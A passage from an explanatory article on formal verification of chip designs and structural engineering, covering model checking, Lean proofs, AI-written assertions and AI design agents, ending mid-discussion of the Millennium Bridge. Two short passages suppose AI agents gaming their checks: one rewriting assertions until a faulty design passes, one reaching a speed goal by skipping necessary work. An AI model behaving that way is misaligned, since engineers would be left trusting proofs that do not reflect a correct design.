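assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst) !(g0 && g1));
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst) r0 |-> s_eventually g0);
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst) r1 |-> s_eventually g1);
```

The text before each property makes the tool check it on every tick except during a reset. The first assertion forbids two grants at once. The other two require that a grant eventually follows every request. The symbol `|->` means "if the left side holds, the right side must hold too".

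If somebody replaced the last two lines of the circuit with `assign g0 = 0` and `assign g1 = 0`, the arbiter would never grant anything. The first assertion would still hold, and a model checker would report it as proved, even though no level reading would ever reach the memory.

The "eventually" assertions rule this circuit out. No single tick can refute them, because the grant might still come later. The model checker therefore looks for a run in which a request is waiting and the circuit returns to an earlier state without granting it. Repeating that loop forever gives an endless run with no grant.

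The original arbiter also fails these assertions as they stand. Circuit 0 could make a request when it is not its turn, withdraw it before the next tick and never ask again. The engineer can exclude this with an environment assumption that a circuit keeps asking until it gets a grant:

```
assume property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst) (r0 && !g0) |=> r0);
```

Here `|=>` refers to the next tick, and circuit 1 needs the same assumption. With both in place, every request receives its grant on the same tick or the next. Somebody still has to prove that the two circuits behave this way. For a real controller, it would also be better to assert the one-tick limit directly, since "eventually" sets no limit on how long a reading can wait.

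### Bounded search and induction

To look for a double grant, a model checker can write out the arbiter's behaviour over a fixed number of ticks, say 500, as one formula:

start(s₀) ∧ step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ step(s₄₉₉, s₅₀₀) ∧ (double grant in s₀ or … or s₅₀₀)

Each s stands for the stored bits and inputs on one tick, and ∧ means "and". The "start" part is true of the state after a reset, and each "step" part is true if the circuit can go from one state to the next. A solver looks for values that make the whole formula true, which would describe a run with a double grant. If there are none, no sequence of inputs can cause a double grant in the first 500 ticks, but one could still occur on tick 501.

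Suppose a designer adds a counter to the arbiter and mistakenly makes both turn bits become 1 when the counter reaches 110,000. A search of 500 ticks would miss this fault. A search deep enough to find it would need about 110,000 copies of the circuit in the formula, which is usually too many for a design of realistic size. Simulation can run that long, but each run tries only one sequence of inputs, and the fault shows only if both circuits make requests at the right moment.

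Induction has no such limit on depth, because the tool only has to show that the property holds after a reset and that each tick preserves it. For the original arbiter, the proof that each tick preserves the property fails at first. The solver finds a state in which both turn bits are 1 but only circuit 0 is making a request, so there is only one grant. On the next tick, both circuits make requests and both receive grants. The arbiter can never reach such a state, but the solver considers every state in which the property holds, including unreachable ones.

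The remedy is to prove a stronger invariant, that exactly one of `t0` and `t1` is 1. This is true after a reset, and swapping the bits preserves it, so it holds at every tick and makes a double grant impossible. If the designer had added the faulty counter, the proof would fail at the preservation step, because a single tick from a count of 109,999 breaks the invariant. The solver would find this without working through the earlier ticks.

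Model checkers can find many invariants automatically, but large designs often need one that a person has to devise. Language models struggled with invariants in the 2025 Dafny experiments. An AI that could reliably find them would let engineers prove chip properties that bounded search cannot settle.

### Aristotle on chips and fusion software

On October 27, 2026, Harmonic extended its Aristotle system to C programs and Verilog designs. According to Harmonic's *Aristotle*, a conventional compiler with no AI translates the design and its assertions into Lean. If an engineer describes a property in English instead, an AI writes the theorem. AI then proposes proof steps, and Lean's kernel checks them. Aristotle reports each property as proved, with a list of assumptions; refuted, with a counterexample the engineer can run; or unresolved.

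Tensordyne, which designs AI chips, used Aristotle on its own Verilog. In the company's hardest block, Aristotle found faults that appear only after 110,000 clock ticks. A chip running at a billion ticks a second reaches that point in about 0.11 milliseconds, so a customer's chip could hit the faults almost as soon as it started. Tensordyne's engineers can check such a finding without trusting Aristotle by replaying the counterexample. Jonathan Ko, a verification engineer at Tensordyne, says Aristotle also compares the company's written specifications with the Verilog and points out ambiguities.

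A "proved" result requires more trust. The compiler must represent Verilog correctly in Lean, someone must read any theorem the AI wrote from an English description, and the listed assumptions must be true of the rest of the chip. If the arbiter's proof assumes that a circuit keeps requesting until it gets a grant, a fault in that circuit can still leave a request unanswered.

Researchers from General Atomics, which runs the DIII-D National Fusion Facility in San Diego, tried Aristotle on equipment closer to infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* (2026) describes two exercises. In one, Aristotle examined Verilog already in use in an instrument that measures the plasma with laser light, and found several rare errors that might have taken people days to find.

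In the other, Aristotle received a research paper and a 254-word prompt. It wrote a C version of a calculation from the facility's plasma control system, and a Verilog version to run faster on an FPGA. It then proved, on the first attempt, that the two versions give bit-for-bit identical results. All the work took four hours. Aristotle also verified the safety of the C code, according to Mitchell Clark of DIII-D. For C, this means proving that a program has no undefined behaviour, such as reading outside its memory.

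The equivalence proof lets physicists review the C version, which is easier to read, and know that the Verilog does the same. But the proof does not show that either version follows the research paper. If Aristotle had got a formula wrong when it wrote the C, the Verilog would contain the same mistake and the proof would still succeed. DIII-D could check for this by comparing the result with its existing control software, but a laboratory building its first controller would have to rely on its physicists to read the C. The proof also assumes that the C compiler, the FPGA tools and the instruments' readings are correct.

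### AI-written assertions

Writing assertions takes skill and time, so researchers have asked language models to do it. The resulting assertions may all be true of a design but catch few faults, like the arbiter's first assertion on its own. An assertion can also pass vacuously, because the situation it describes never arises. For example, if requests stay active, the turn-taking arbiter never keeps one waiting five ticks, so "If a request has waited five ticks, sound the alarm" passes even though the arbiter has no alarm.

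In *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026), Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis of the University of Edinburgh measured how many faults such assertions catch. They used GPT-5.4 to write assertions for existing designs. Their software then planted small faults in a design, 20 in each round, and checked each faulty version separately. In the arbiter, for example, a planted fault might replace `g0 = r0 && t0` with `g0 = 0`. If the assertions still passed on a faulty version, the software gave that version to the model, which tried to strengthen them.

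On six of the seven designs, the assertions caught between 90% and 100% of the valid faults. Some of the faults they missed were harmless, such as edits to unused parts of the Verilog. On the seventh design, a memory controller, they caught only 36.8%, and further rounds did not help. Krishnamurthy and colleagues explain that some planted faults changed the controller's timing in ways that did not show within the search limit of 500 ticks. This is plausible because a typical memory chip of this kind must be refreshed about every 7.8 microseconds, or 780 ticks of a 100 MHz clock, so an error in the refresh timing could first appear well after the search limit.

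The high scores on the other designs are also limited as evidence, because the model could see the existing design when it wrote the assertions and the experiment treated that design as correct. If the designer had made a mistake, the model could have written an assertion requiring that mistake, and the score would have gone up when the assertion flagged a version without it. The experiment therefore measures how well the assertions detect changes to a design, not whether the design does what its users need.

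In the same study, Z3 ran out of time on three designs that the other three solvers all completed. A simple rule based on a design's structure chose the fastest solver in every case and roughly halved the average time compared with always using the best single solver. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote explanations of eight failed proofs. Only three explanations were accurate at first, but all eight were accurate after the researchers improved the prompt and added hints for the two hardest cases.

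*From Language to Logic* (Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar, 2026) starts instead from a description in ordinary language. Its agent looks up the relevant signals in the design, writes assertions, and revises them over up to three rounds of feedback from JasperGold, a commercial model checker. Starting from the description should make the agent less likely to copy a designer's mistake. However, a failed proof may mean that either the assertion or the design is wrong. If the agent always responded by changing the assertion, it would end up with a successful proof even when the design was faulty.

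Das, Jha and colleagues kept the assertions fixed and asked a language model to repair the design. In *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs*, they planted faults in a RISC-V processor, gave the language model the assertions that failed, and checked every proposed repair with the model checker JasperGold. The method repaired up to 98% of faults confined to one line and 93% of those spread over several. This is a good use of an unreliable language model, because the model checker automatically rejects repairs that fail the assertions. But a repair could satisfy the assertions and still break something they do not cover.

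### AI-written chip descriptions

Most benchmarks for AI-written Verilog test whether a design is correct by simulating it. *VeriInteresting* (2026) points out that equivalence checking would cover every input, but it needs a trusted design to compare with. Benchmark builders supply one, and *RTL-BenchLS* (2026) uses equivalence checking for many of its tasks. A company can also use it when an AI optimises an existing design. For a new chip, the company usually has no trusted design, so it has to rely on assertions, simulation or a simpler model of what the chip should do.

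Scores on these benchmarks have risen quickly. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (March 2026) still described the best models' scores as relatively low on CVDP, a large set of tasks in writing, debugging and verifying Verilog. *HORIZON*, an agent that repeatedly revises a design and tests the result, completed nine categories of CVDP with no human help. It also completed three other benchmarks, including VerilogEval, which checks designs by simulation, so a perfect score there means only that the designs passed their tests.

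### A processor from 219 words

Krishna and colleagues at the company Verkor gave their agent a 219-word requirements document and a simulator that shows what a RISC-V processor should do. In 12 hours the agent wrote several versions of a small processor, tested and debugged them, and produced finished layouts. The best version scored about as well on a standard speed test as an Intel laptop processor from 2011. Its clock reached 1.48 GHz, a little short of the required 1.6 GHz. The layouts use a 7-nanometre process that universities created for research, so no factory can manufacture them as they stand.

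The agent accepted its design based on simulation, without a formal proof. It ran test programs on the new processor and on the reference simulator and compared the results. This caught a serious fault early on. After a jump, the processor should discard the instruction it has already fetched from the old location, but it was executing that instruction and storing a wrong value. The agent found the cause by tracing the signals clock cycle by clock cycle. The comparison would miss a similar fault that occurred only with a combination of instructions absent from the test programs.

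Krishna and colleagues also found that the agent depended heavily on precise requirements. When they left out a limit on the average number of ticks per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. They expect experienced chip designers to remain essential to guide such agents.

AI agents wrote the design for a University of Tokyo processor, while Itoh and Kadomoto set the goals and approved the work (*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, 2026). The processor can start three instructions at once and carry them out in a different order from the program's. The agents checked each completed instruction against a reference model in simulation. The final design also had to give matching results in a full simulation and two runs on a real FPGA.

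At one point the agents added a new way of predicting what a program would do next. It saved time in a short test of 10 iterations, but over 8,000 iterations the processor needed about 10% more ticks. The slowdown began at iteration 238, roughly 40 million ticks into the run. One of the processor's predictors had got stuck making an instruction wait, which prevented the event that would have corrected the prediction. The answers were still right, so comparing results would not have revealed the problem, and a bounded search of a few hundred ticks would not have reached it. In principle, an assertion that the predictor can always recover might have exposed the loop directly, much as the "eventually" assertions exposed the arbiter that never granted anything.

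Some projects now require proof before they accept a design change. In one, an agent proposed 73 changes to a RISC-V processor, and each had to pass a set of formal checks. Ten changes succeeded and together improved the processor's speed score by 92% in under 10 hours, according to AI Beat's *When the Agent Designs the Chip*. The formal checks are particularly useful here because the agent's goal is speed, which it could achieve by designing a processor that skips necessary work.

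At Architect Labs, two architects wrote a high-level specification for an AI accelerator called Redwood, and an AI system produced the rest in less than two weeks, including the Verilog, the tests and the formal proofs (*Redwood*, 2026). A small version runs on an FPGA, but the project is still a prototype (Peddie, *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*). Since the same system wrote the design and chose the properties to prove, a buyer would want the two architects, or someone else who understands the intended use, to read those properties.

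## Can a machine check a structural design against a building code?

A building code is a published set of rules that structures must satisfy, such as the Eurocodes, which engineers use in most of Europe. Software already does much of the checking, and AI agents have begun to use it to correct their own designs. Very little of this checking is formal verification. The software usually checks one design at a time by calculation, and its users rarely have a proof that it is correct. How much could be proved depends partly on the rules, because some are formulas, some need a numerical simulation and some call for an engineer's judgement.

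### Formulas, simulations and judgement

Many clauses in a building code give a formula and a limit. Blueprints' *Formulas*, which tracks the conversion of Eurocode formulas to Python, lists 602 formulas from a 2023 draft of the code for concrete structures. Formulas like these are easy to write in a formal language. Because Lean is also a programming language, an engineer can write a calculation and its specification side by side, as *LeanBET* (2026) does for calculations of surface area. This avoids translating the program into a separate verification language, which can introduce mistakes. But many of a building code's constants come from laboratory tests on concrete or steel, so a proof has to take them as environment assumptions.

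Some structures are too irregular for a formula. The engineer then builds a finite-element model, which divides the structure into small pieces and calculates how they push on one another. The Eurocode for steel has a part about this, EN 1993-1-14, which *Structural steel design assisted by finite element analysis* introduces. If the structure springs back when the load goes away, the model comes down to one large equation:

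K u = f

In the equation Ku = f, f lists the forces on the joints between pieces, u lists the unknown movements of those joints, and K describes how stiffly the pieces resist. Proving a whole solver correct would be a big project, but a proof assistant could check a single answer with less work. It would multiply K by the solver's u, see how far the result is from f, and use a lower bound on the structure's stiffness to deduce how far u could be from the exact solution. This is similar to checking a SAT solver's certificate with a separate program. The check would confirm that the solver had solved the model's equations, but not that the pieces are small enough or that the model resembles the building.

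Requirements that depend on judgement are the hardest to formalise. The Eurocodes require, for example, that an explosion or a collision should not cause damage out of proportion to its cause, but they cannot define "out of proportion" for every building. A project team can substitute a precise requirement, such as "the building still stands after the loss of any one column". A machine can check that, but a person has to decide whether it is a fair substitute. Someone also has to identify the right loads to check. London's Millennium Bridge swayed when people walked across it because its designers had not anticipated the sideways forces from a crowd.

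### A beam and its theorem

Suppose a steel beam spans 6 m between two walls and carries a floor. It is an IPE 300, a standard I-shaped section 300 mm deep, in S355 steel, which starts to yield at 355 newtons per square millimetre. The permanent load, mostly the floor's own weight, is 10 kN per metre of beam. The variable load, from people and furniture, is 15 kN per metre. (A kilonewton is roughly the weight of 100 kg.) To allow for uncertainty, the Eurocodes multiply the permanent load by 1.35 and the variable load by 1.5:

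1.35 × 10 + 1.5 × 15 = 36 kN/m

Each wall carries half of the total. If w is the load per metre and L is the span, the bending moment at a distance x from one wall is wx(L − x)/2. An engineer would normally look up the maximum, which is wL²/8 at midspan. A proof has to cover every point along the beam, and one line of algebra does it:

wL²/8 − wx(L − x)/2 = w(L − 2x)²/8

The right-hand side contains a square, so it can't be negative, and the moment never exceeds wL²/8. For this beam that is 36 × 6² / 8 = 162 kNm. The section's bending resistance is its plastic modulus, 628 cm³, times the yield strength, or about 223 kNm. The beam therefore passes the bending check with more than a quarter of its strength unused.

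So far this is ordinary engineering arithmetic for one pair of loads. In Lean, a short theorem extends it to all smaller loads:

```
theorem bending_ok (g q : ℝ) (hg : g ≤ 10) (hq : q ≤ 15) :
    (27/20 * g + 3/2 * q) * 36 / 8 ≤ 223 := by
  linarith
```

The permanent load is `g`, the variable load is `q`, and the fractions are the factors 1.35 and 1.5. The command `linarith` tries to derive the conclusion by adding up the assumptions. The permanent load contributes at most 60.75 kNm and the variable load at most 101.25 kNm, for a total of at most 162 kNm. The owner can put any lighter floor or smaller crowd on the beam without a new calculation.

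Checking only the fully loaded case is enough here because the beam has just two supports. If a beam runs over several supports, removing the load from one span can increase the bending in the next, so an engineer has to consider different patterns of loading. A theorem about only the fully loaded case would not cover the worst case for such a beam.

A person worked out the 223 and the division by 8, and Lean checked only the inequality between them. The theorem contains no reference to steel or walls. A fuller version would define the span, section and yield strength, and derive both numbers inside Lean. The actual strength of the delivered steel would still be an environment assumption.

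### What the bending theorem does not cover

Floors also must not sag too much. Engineers check this with the unfactored loads, which total 25 kN per metre, and the formula for the sag at midspan is

5wL⁴ / (384EI) = 24.04 mm

where E is the stiffness of steel, 210,000 N/mm², and I is a property of the section's shape, 8,356 cm⁴. A common limit is the span divided by 250, which is 24 mm. The beam fails by 0.04 mm, less than the thickness of a sheet of paper.

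Lean could prove this failure as firmly as it proved the bending check. The next standard size up, an IPE 330, would sag only about 17 mm. But an engineer might reasonably overrule the failure, since nobody knows the load on a floor to within 0.2%, or ask the steelworks to curve the beam slightly upwards beforehand. A formal rule allows that discretion only if somebody writes it in, for instance as a tolerance on the limit.

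The beam can also buckle sideways. If nothing holds its compressed top edge in place, the beam may twist and fail well before the steel yields. A concrete floor fixed to the beam usually prevents this. Without any restraint between the walls, the usual formula gives a buckling moment of roughly 100 kNm, below the 162 kNm the beam has to carry. The bending theorem would still be true, but its 223 kNm would be the wrong resistance to compare with the 162 kNm.

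*Steel Beam*, the description of a commercial calculator, lists separate checks for bending, sideways buckling, shear, buckling of the web and three limits on sag. Each would need its own theorem, and the list is incomplete. The steel Eurocode also has formulas for bending combined with shear or with a force along the beam, which Structural Basics (2023), an engineer's formula sheet, says it leaves out. Somebody has to compare the theorems with the building code, because a valid proof of one check doesn't show whether another is missing.

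Even with a complete set of proofs, the beam could still fail. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework*, explain that safety factors in modern building codes are based on probabilities of failure. Engineers treat loads and strengths as random quantities and express the chance of failure as a reliability index, which is higher for safer structures. A usual Eurocode target for ordinary buildings is 3.8 over 50 years, which means a failure chance of about 7 in 100,000. The factors 1.35 and 1.5 are high enough that designs satisfying the formulas should come close to such a target. The theorem covers loads up to 10 and 15 kN per metre, and the building code accepts a small risk that the real loads will be higher.

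### Automated compliance checking

A building can have thousands of beams, pipes and walls, so engineers want software to find the relevant rules and apply them. Many design teams keep a building information model, a three-dimensional model in which each component is an object with a name and properties. Software for automated compliance checking reads the finished model and looks for violations. Researchers have worked on such software for more than 15 years, and some now use language models to turn written clauses into rules a computer can run.

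Song (2026), in *Engineering as Code*, argues that these checkers give so many false alarms because the model mainly records shapes. If a pipe passes through a wall and nobody has drawn the hole, the software reports a clash. The overlap is real, but the software can't determine whether the designer meant the pipe to go there. After enough false alarms, designers start to ignore the list of clashes, including the real errors in it.

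Inconsistent names can also cause a checker to miss objects. A rule might require 50 mm of clearance around every duct whose name begins with "DUCT-SUPPLY". If another firm names its ducts differently, the rule skips them without warning, so someone has to rename the objects before each check. For the steel beam, a checker might easily find the section and the span but be unable to determine whether the floor is fixed firmly enough to stop sideways buckling. Even for fire rules, which Song considers the most mature area, a recent method reached only 84.3% accuracy.

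### Engineering as Code

Song, who works at an engineering consultancy in Hangzhou, proposes that engineers should write designs as text from the start and generate the drawings from the text. Chip designers already work this way with Verilog. Song's design language, ADL, keeps separate files for what the parts are, how they fit together and where they go. One file might list a server's height as two units and its power use as 600 watts. Another might specify that the server mounts in a particular rack, starting at unit 10, and must not be deeper than the rack. Because the second file records that the server belongs inside the rack, a checker doesn't report a clash.

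The rules come in layers, with the cheap ones first. The last column below applies them to the steel beam.

| Layer | What it checks | For the beam |
|---|---|---|
| L0–L1 | Whether each file is readable and complete | Is there a span, and is it a number? |
| L2 | Whether references and connections match | Does the catalogue contain an IPE 300? |
| L3 | Engineering rules that need only arithmetic | Is 162 kNm less than 223 kNm? |
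| L4 | Whether parts collide, first with simple boxes and then with exact shapes | Does a duct cross the beam? |
| L5 | Physical simulation | How does the whole floor vibrate? |
| L6 | An expert's approval | Is an engineer willing to sign the design? |

Song's software handles the layers up to the simple boxes and leaves exact geometry, simulation and approval to other tools and to people. Under the proposal, an authorised engineer could also waive a rule, but would have to record the reason, the approver and any extra tests the waiver makes necessary. So far, the prototype offers only a command to skip a rule and a setting to treat it as a warning.

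The main test was a design for telecom racks. Song reports in the introduction that the prototype checked 64 rules in under 200 milliseconds, but gives 30 rules for the same design in the detailed evaluation. With either number of rules, the check would be fast enough for an AI to run on every draft as it works. Song then put 15 deliberate errors into the design, such as an overloaded power supply and two servers in the same slot. The software found all 15 and raised no false alarms. This result is encouraging, but the test was not very demanding because the rules already covered these kinds of errors. Song also did not run a conventional compliance checker on the same design for comparison. The test included little structural checking. One rule compares the total weight in a rack with the rack's capacity, and no rule calculates bending or sag.

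### Why rule checking is not theorem proving

A rule checker tests one design at a time and reports whether its numbers satisfy the rule. For the beam, it would compute 162, compare it with 223 and print "pass". If the variable load changed to 14 kN per metre, the checker would have to run again, though this matters little when a check takes milliseconds. The Lean theorem already covers the new load.

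The larger difference is what the user has to trust. Lean's kernel checks each step of a proof, but nothing comparable checks the Python code for Song's rules. Song had to fix one rule that treated an empty entry as a valid value and so rejected good designs. Another rule still warns that the gap between two racks is −600 mm and should be at least 600 mm. A negative gap would mean the racks overlap, so either the layout or the rule probably contains a mistake.

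An engineer could combine the two methods by writing the rule in Lean, proving once that it correctly represents the formula for every design, and then running it as an ordinary program. The result would still depend on someone choosing the right rules.

### AI agents that use a structural solver

Language models are poor at structural arithmetic, so several research groups have them propose designs and use conventional software for the calculations. In Jeon and colleagues' system, for example, agents set up a reliability problem and explain the answer, but a solver always calculates the failure probability. SINTEF's *Can we trust AI with critical engineering calculations?* raises the question of whether anyone can trace an AI's calculation back to a published standard.

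*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework...* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designs beams, trusses and small frames and checks them against Chinese building codes. A language model proposes dimensions, a finite-element program calculates the stresses and movements, and a checker compares them with the limits in the codes. If the design fails, the model receives a list showing which clauses it violated and by how much, and tries again up to ten times. For the steel beam, the list would show that the sag was 0.04 mm over the limit, and the model would probably choose a deeper section. On 44 test cases, compliance rose from 56.8% without this loop to 98.6% with it, and the choice between two language models made no detectable difference.

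Luo and colleagues also tested the finite-element program, which few such projects do. Its results had to agree with textbook solutions to within 1%, or with a separate commercial program to within 2 or 3%. That is accurate enough for most designs, but the steel beam missed its limit by only about a sixth of 1%, so a program that barely met the standard could have passed or failed the beam.

A reported compliance rate does not always show how many designs meet the building code. *A Lightweight Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Concrete Barrier Design* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.3% compliance on 60 road barriers for a small model with a calculation tool, against 11.7% for the best model without one. A barrier complied if its strength was between 1.4 and 1.6 times the crash force in the American bridge code, a range that Wang and colleagues chose themselves. Designs above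 the range counted as failures even though they were strong enough. In 50 attempts at a barrier that had to resist 240 kN, one model without the tool produced designs with an average strength of 1,499 kN. The tool clearly made the designs more accurate, but the 11.7% is not the share of barriers that were strong enough.

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *RAC* that a similar division of work was effective for circuit boards. Nine models averaged 90.9% when they chose which parts belonged together and tools calculated the positions.

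### The Vibe Building experiment

In *Vibe Building*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to whole buildings in experiments in September 2026. Their agent receives a site and a written brief, a sketch or photographs. The site determines which of six families of building codes applies: Chinese, European, American, Japanese, Indian or New Zealand. The agent must then design a concrete frame that meets the relevant limits on wind and earthquake response.

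A physics engine, which is a finite-element program with the limits built in, has sole power to accept a design. For each upper limit it calculates a margin:

margin = (limit − calculated value) / limit

The steel beam's sag would have a margin of (24 − 24.04)/24, or about −0.002. The engine accepts a building only if no margin is negative, so it would reject this one, and nothing the language model writes can change that result.

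The language model first chooses the general arrangement, such as a concrete core or stiff walls. An ordinary search program then looks for the thinnest square columns that pass, from 0.30 m to 2.50 m in steps of 50 mm. It tries the thickest first. If that passes, it repeatedly halves the range, in at most six more trials, and then confirms the answer. If even the thickest columns fail, the language model checks which limits the building violated and makes one change, such as adding a wall. After three changes or 15 simulations, the agent stops and reports that it has found no acceptable design.

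The halving works only if thicker columns never make a building worse, which is usually but not always true. Jiang and colleagues prove on paper that when this assumption fails, the design may use more concrete than it needs, but the final confirmation prevents a design the engine has rejected from being accepted.

### Results on 130 buildings

The benchmark contains 3,577 buildings, but the main results come from 130 of them, with three attempts at each. Jiang and colleagues first ran an exhaustive search, without a language model, on 3,216 of the buildings. It solved 1,836 by resizing columns and beams and another 345 by adding cores or walls, but could not solve the remaining 1,035. The 130 are a sample of the 345, the only group that separated good agents from bad ones.

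Each accepted design then went through three checks that were not used in the search. One tested the design against a recorded earthquake, another tested it against wind records, and the third examined the proportions of the beams. The table gives the share of all attempts that passed.

| Language model | Checks during the search | Earthquake | Wind | Beam proportions | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
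| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91% | 61% | 70% | 46% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 62% | 71% | 43% | 28% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 77% | 58% | 69% | 35% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 Fast | 77% | 59% | 67% | 40% | 27% |

With the best model, more than half of the designs that the physics engine accepted failed at least one further check. Beams caused the most failures. One rule in the Chinese codes requires a beam's clear length to be at least four times its depth. In this system, thicker columns come with deeper beams and also reduce the clear length between columns. With columns 6 m apart and the standard setting, any column thicker than 1.43 m breaks the rule. The search made columns thicker before it tried anything else, so its designs often exceeded that limit.

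When Jiang and colleagues put the beam rule inside the loop, the share of designs that passed the checks during the search fell from 91% to 62%, but the share that passed everything rose from 36% to 45%. The buildings also needed about 10% less concrete. If a rule isn't among the checks an agent works towards, nothing in the search makes the agent follow it.

Four general-purpose coding agents worked on the same buildings with the same engine as a tool, but decided when to stop and what to submit. Their results depended heavily on the language model. OpenAI's Codex passed the search checks in 83% of attempts with GLM 5.2 Fast and in 14% with Qwen3.8-Flash. The physics-engine loop's results varied less and were usually better, although another agent did slightly better on the combined checks with GLM 5.2 Fast (31% to 27%).

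### A language model as the judge

Jiang and colleagues then replaced the physics engine with a language model as judge and kept the rest of the loop. On 60 of the buildings, again with three attempts each, the judge accepted 49% of the designs. Only 21% met the limits, so 58% of the designs it accepted did not. A stronger model as judge was hardly better, at 57%. With the physics engine checking designs, 78% of attempts on the same buildings succeeded.

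The judge received the brief, the limits and the dimensions, but none of the engine's calculations. The experiment therefore shows that these models cannot work out a building's movements from its dimensions. It did not test how well they would do with a simulation report, although simply comparing the report's numbers with the limits would not require a language model.

The language model's value as a designer was also modest. On a separate set of 59 easier buildings, a plain search program found an acceptable design as often as the agent did. The agent needed far fewer simulations, and its designs passed the later wind test in 72% of cases, compared with 19 to 31% for the search programs. The agent's designs used 5.7% more concrete, which may partly explain their higher pass rate.

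### Limits of the simulations

The engine models the building as elastic, so the modeled building springs back however hard the ground shakes. In a strong earthquake, concrete cracks and steel yields, and engineers usually rely on some yielding to absorb the energy. The earthquake check also uses a single earthquake record for each building and shakes the building in one horizontal direction.

The search and the later checks use the same model of the building, so an error in that model would affect them all. Such an error occurred in one of the illustrations, where a model based on the town hall in Hilversum came out as four separate pieces that moved independently.

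The checks during the search mostly cover the whole building, such as how far each storey leans and how much the building twists. They do not include comparisons like the steel beam's 162 and 223 kNm, because the software does not expose the forces in individual members. Jiang and colleagues call the designs schematic, and no licensed engineer, who would be legally responsible for a real building, has reviewed them.

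### What has been proved so far

No one appears to have published a machine-checked proof that a complete building or bridge satisfies its building code. The nearest example for physical infrastructure may be *Towards the Formal Reliability Analysis of Oil and Gas Pipelines* (2014), which set out to formalise the probability theory behind pipeline reliability in a theorem prover.

Most of the current work is on the mathematics that simulations rely on. In September 2026, Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens proved in *Formalising Linear Elliptic PDE Theory in Lean 4* that, under stated conditions, each equation in a broad class has exactly one solution. The class includes the equation for the sag of a stretched membrane under a small load. A solid beam or wall is more complicated because its movements in three directions depend on one another. Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens describe the formal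 theory of such equations as "still at an early stage".

Finite-element programs approximate the solution to these equations on each small piece with a simple formula, usually a polynomial. *A Rocq Formalization of Simplicial Lagrange Finite Elements* (2026) proves that the values at certain points of a piece determine exactly one such polynomial. It builds on *Finite element method. Detailed proofs to be formalized in Coq* (2024), whose long-term aim is to prove real finite-element programs correct. The 2024 work listed several theories that still needed detailed proofs, including the one that bounds the approximation error. An engineer would need that bound to know whether a calculated sag of 23.9 mm is really under 24 mm. Neighbouring fields are at a similar stage, as *Towards a Formalised Framework for Analog Electronics and Circuit Theory* (2026) illustrates for circuits.

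AI may speed this up considerably. Claude agents wrote the Lean library for Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens, who accepted a change only if the whole library passed Lean's checks with no placeholders or extra axioms. The two mathematicians chose the theorems and compared each formal statement with its ordinary mathematical version. For a building code, engineers would have to make that comparison for hundreds of formulas and decide what to do with the clauses that are not formulas.

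## How can a proved design miss the real requirement?

A proof can be valid and the design still dangerous if the specification differs from what people need. Suppose a railway wants a controller for the barrier at a level crossing, and the requirement is that no train hits anybody. An engineer could leave out a property. If the specification requires the barrier to be down while a train passes but requires no warning beforehand, the barrier could trap a car on the tracks. A property could also hold trivially, such as "Whenever the barrier is fully up and fully down at once, sound the alarm". An environment assumption could be false, for instance that every train needs at least 30 seconds to get from the track sensor to the road. Finally, somebody could translate the requirement wrongly. "When a train is near, the barrier is down" should become

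near → down

where the arrow means "if the left side holds, so does the right". An engineer who writes "near and down" instead has required a train to be near at all times, which no controller can bring about.

Experienced engineers make such mistakes too, as well-known failures in software, structures and chips show.

### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. An A320 slows down using wheel brakes, spoilers (panels that rise from the wings) and reversers (which redirect the engines' thrust forwards). Spoilers and reversers are dangerous in the air. In 1991 a reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767, and all 223 people on board died. The A320's software therefore blocks both until its sensors indicate that the aircraft has landed.

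According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the spoilers could extend if both main landing-gear legs were compressed, each by a load of at least 6,300 kg, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers could deploy only if both legs were compressed. The wheel brakes had a separate condition based on wheel speed.

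The control tower had warned of sudden wind changes, so the pilots came in about 20 knots faster than the usual minimum. The right leg touched the 2,800 m runway 770 m from its start, and the left leg followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 m. Until then the aircraft met neither spoiler condition. The pilot tried the wheel brakes straight after the first contact, but nothing happened. The spoilers and reversers deployed when the left leg touched down, and the wheel brakes became effective only 13 seconds after the first contact, according to *The A320 Accident in Warsaw*. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

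A proof that the software implemented the spoiler and reverser conditions would have passed. The spoilers and reversers deployed when their conditions became true, as specified. The mistake was in an environment assumption:

on the runway → both legs compressed, or wheels on both legs turning fast

The assumption was false for nine seconds. Pilots often lower one wing into a crosswind and so land on one leg first, and the tower had reported a wind from the right. If the engineers had written the assumption down and shown it to pilots, somebody might well have objected. But with a looser condition, a brief touch on one leg could release the spoilers just before the aircraft bounced back into the air. Someone has to weigh the two risks, because a proof cannot.

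Besides the logic, the extra speed, a tailwind and the wet surface contributed to the accident by lengthening the stopping distance. In a later formal causal analysis, Michael Höhl and Peter Ladkin identified fundamental causes that the official report mentioned but did not include in its list of probable causes.

### The Millennium Bridge

London's Millennium Bridge opened on 10 June 2000 and swayed sideways by up to about 7 cm under the first crowds. It closed two days later. Pat Dallard and colleagues at Arup, the firm that engineered the bridge, explained the problem in "The London Millennium Footbridge" (2001).

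The British bridge standard of the time had a check for vertical vibration, because a walker pushes down about twice a second. A walker also pushes sideways, alternately left and right, but much more weakly. If the people in a crowd step at random, most of these pushes cancel. On a deck that is already moving sideways, however, people adjust their balance and tend to push in time with the movement. Arup measured the effect in tests and found that the useful part of each person's sideways force was roughly proportional to the speed of the deck:

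force = k × speed, with k about 300 newtons for each metre per second

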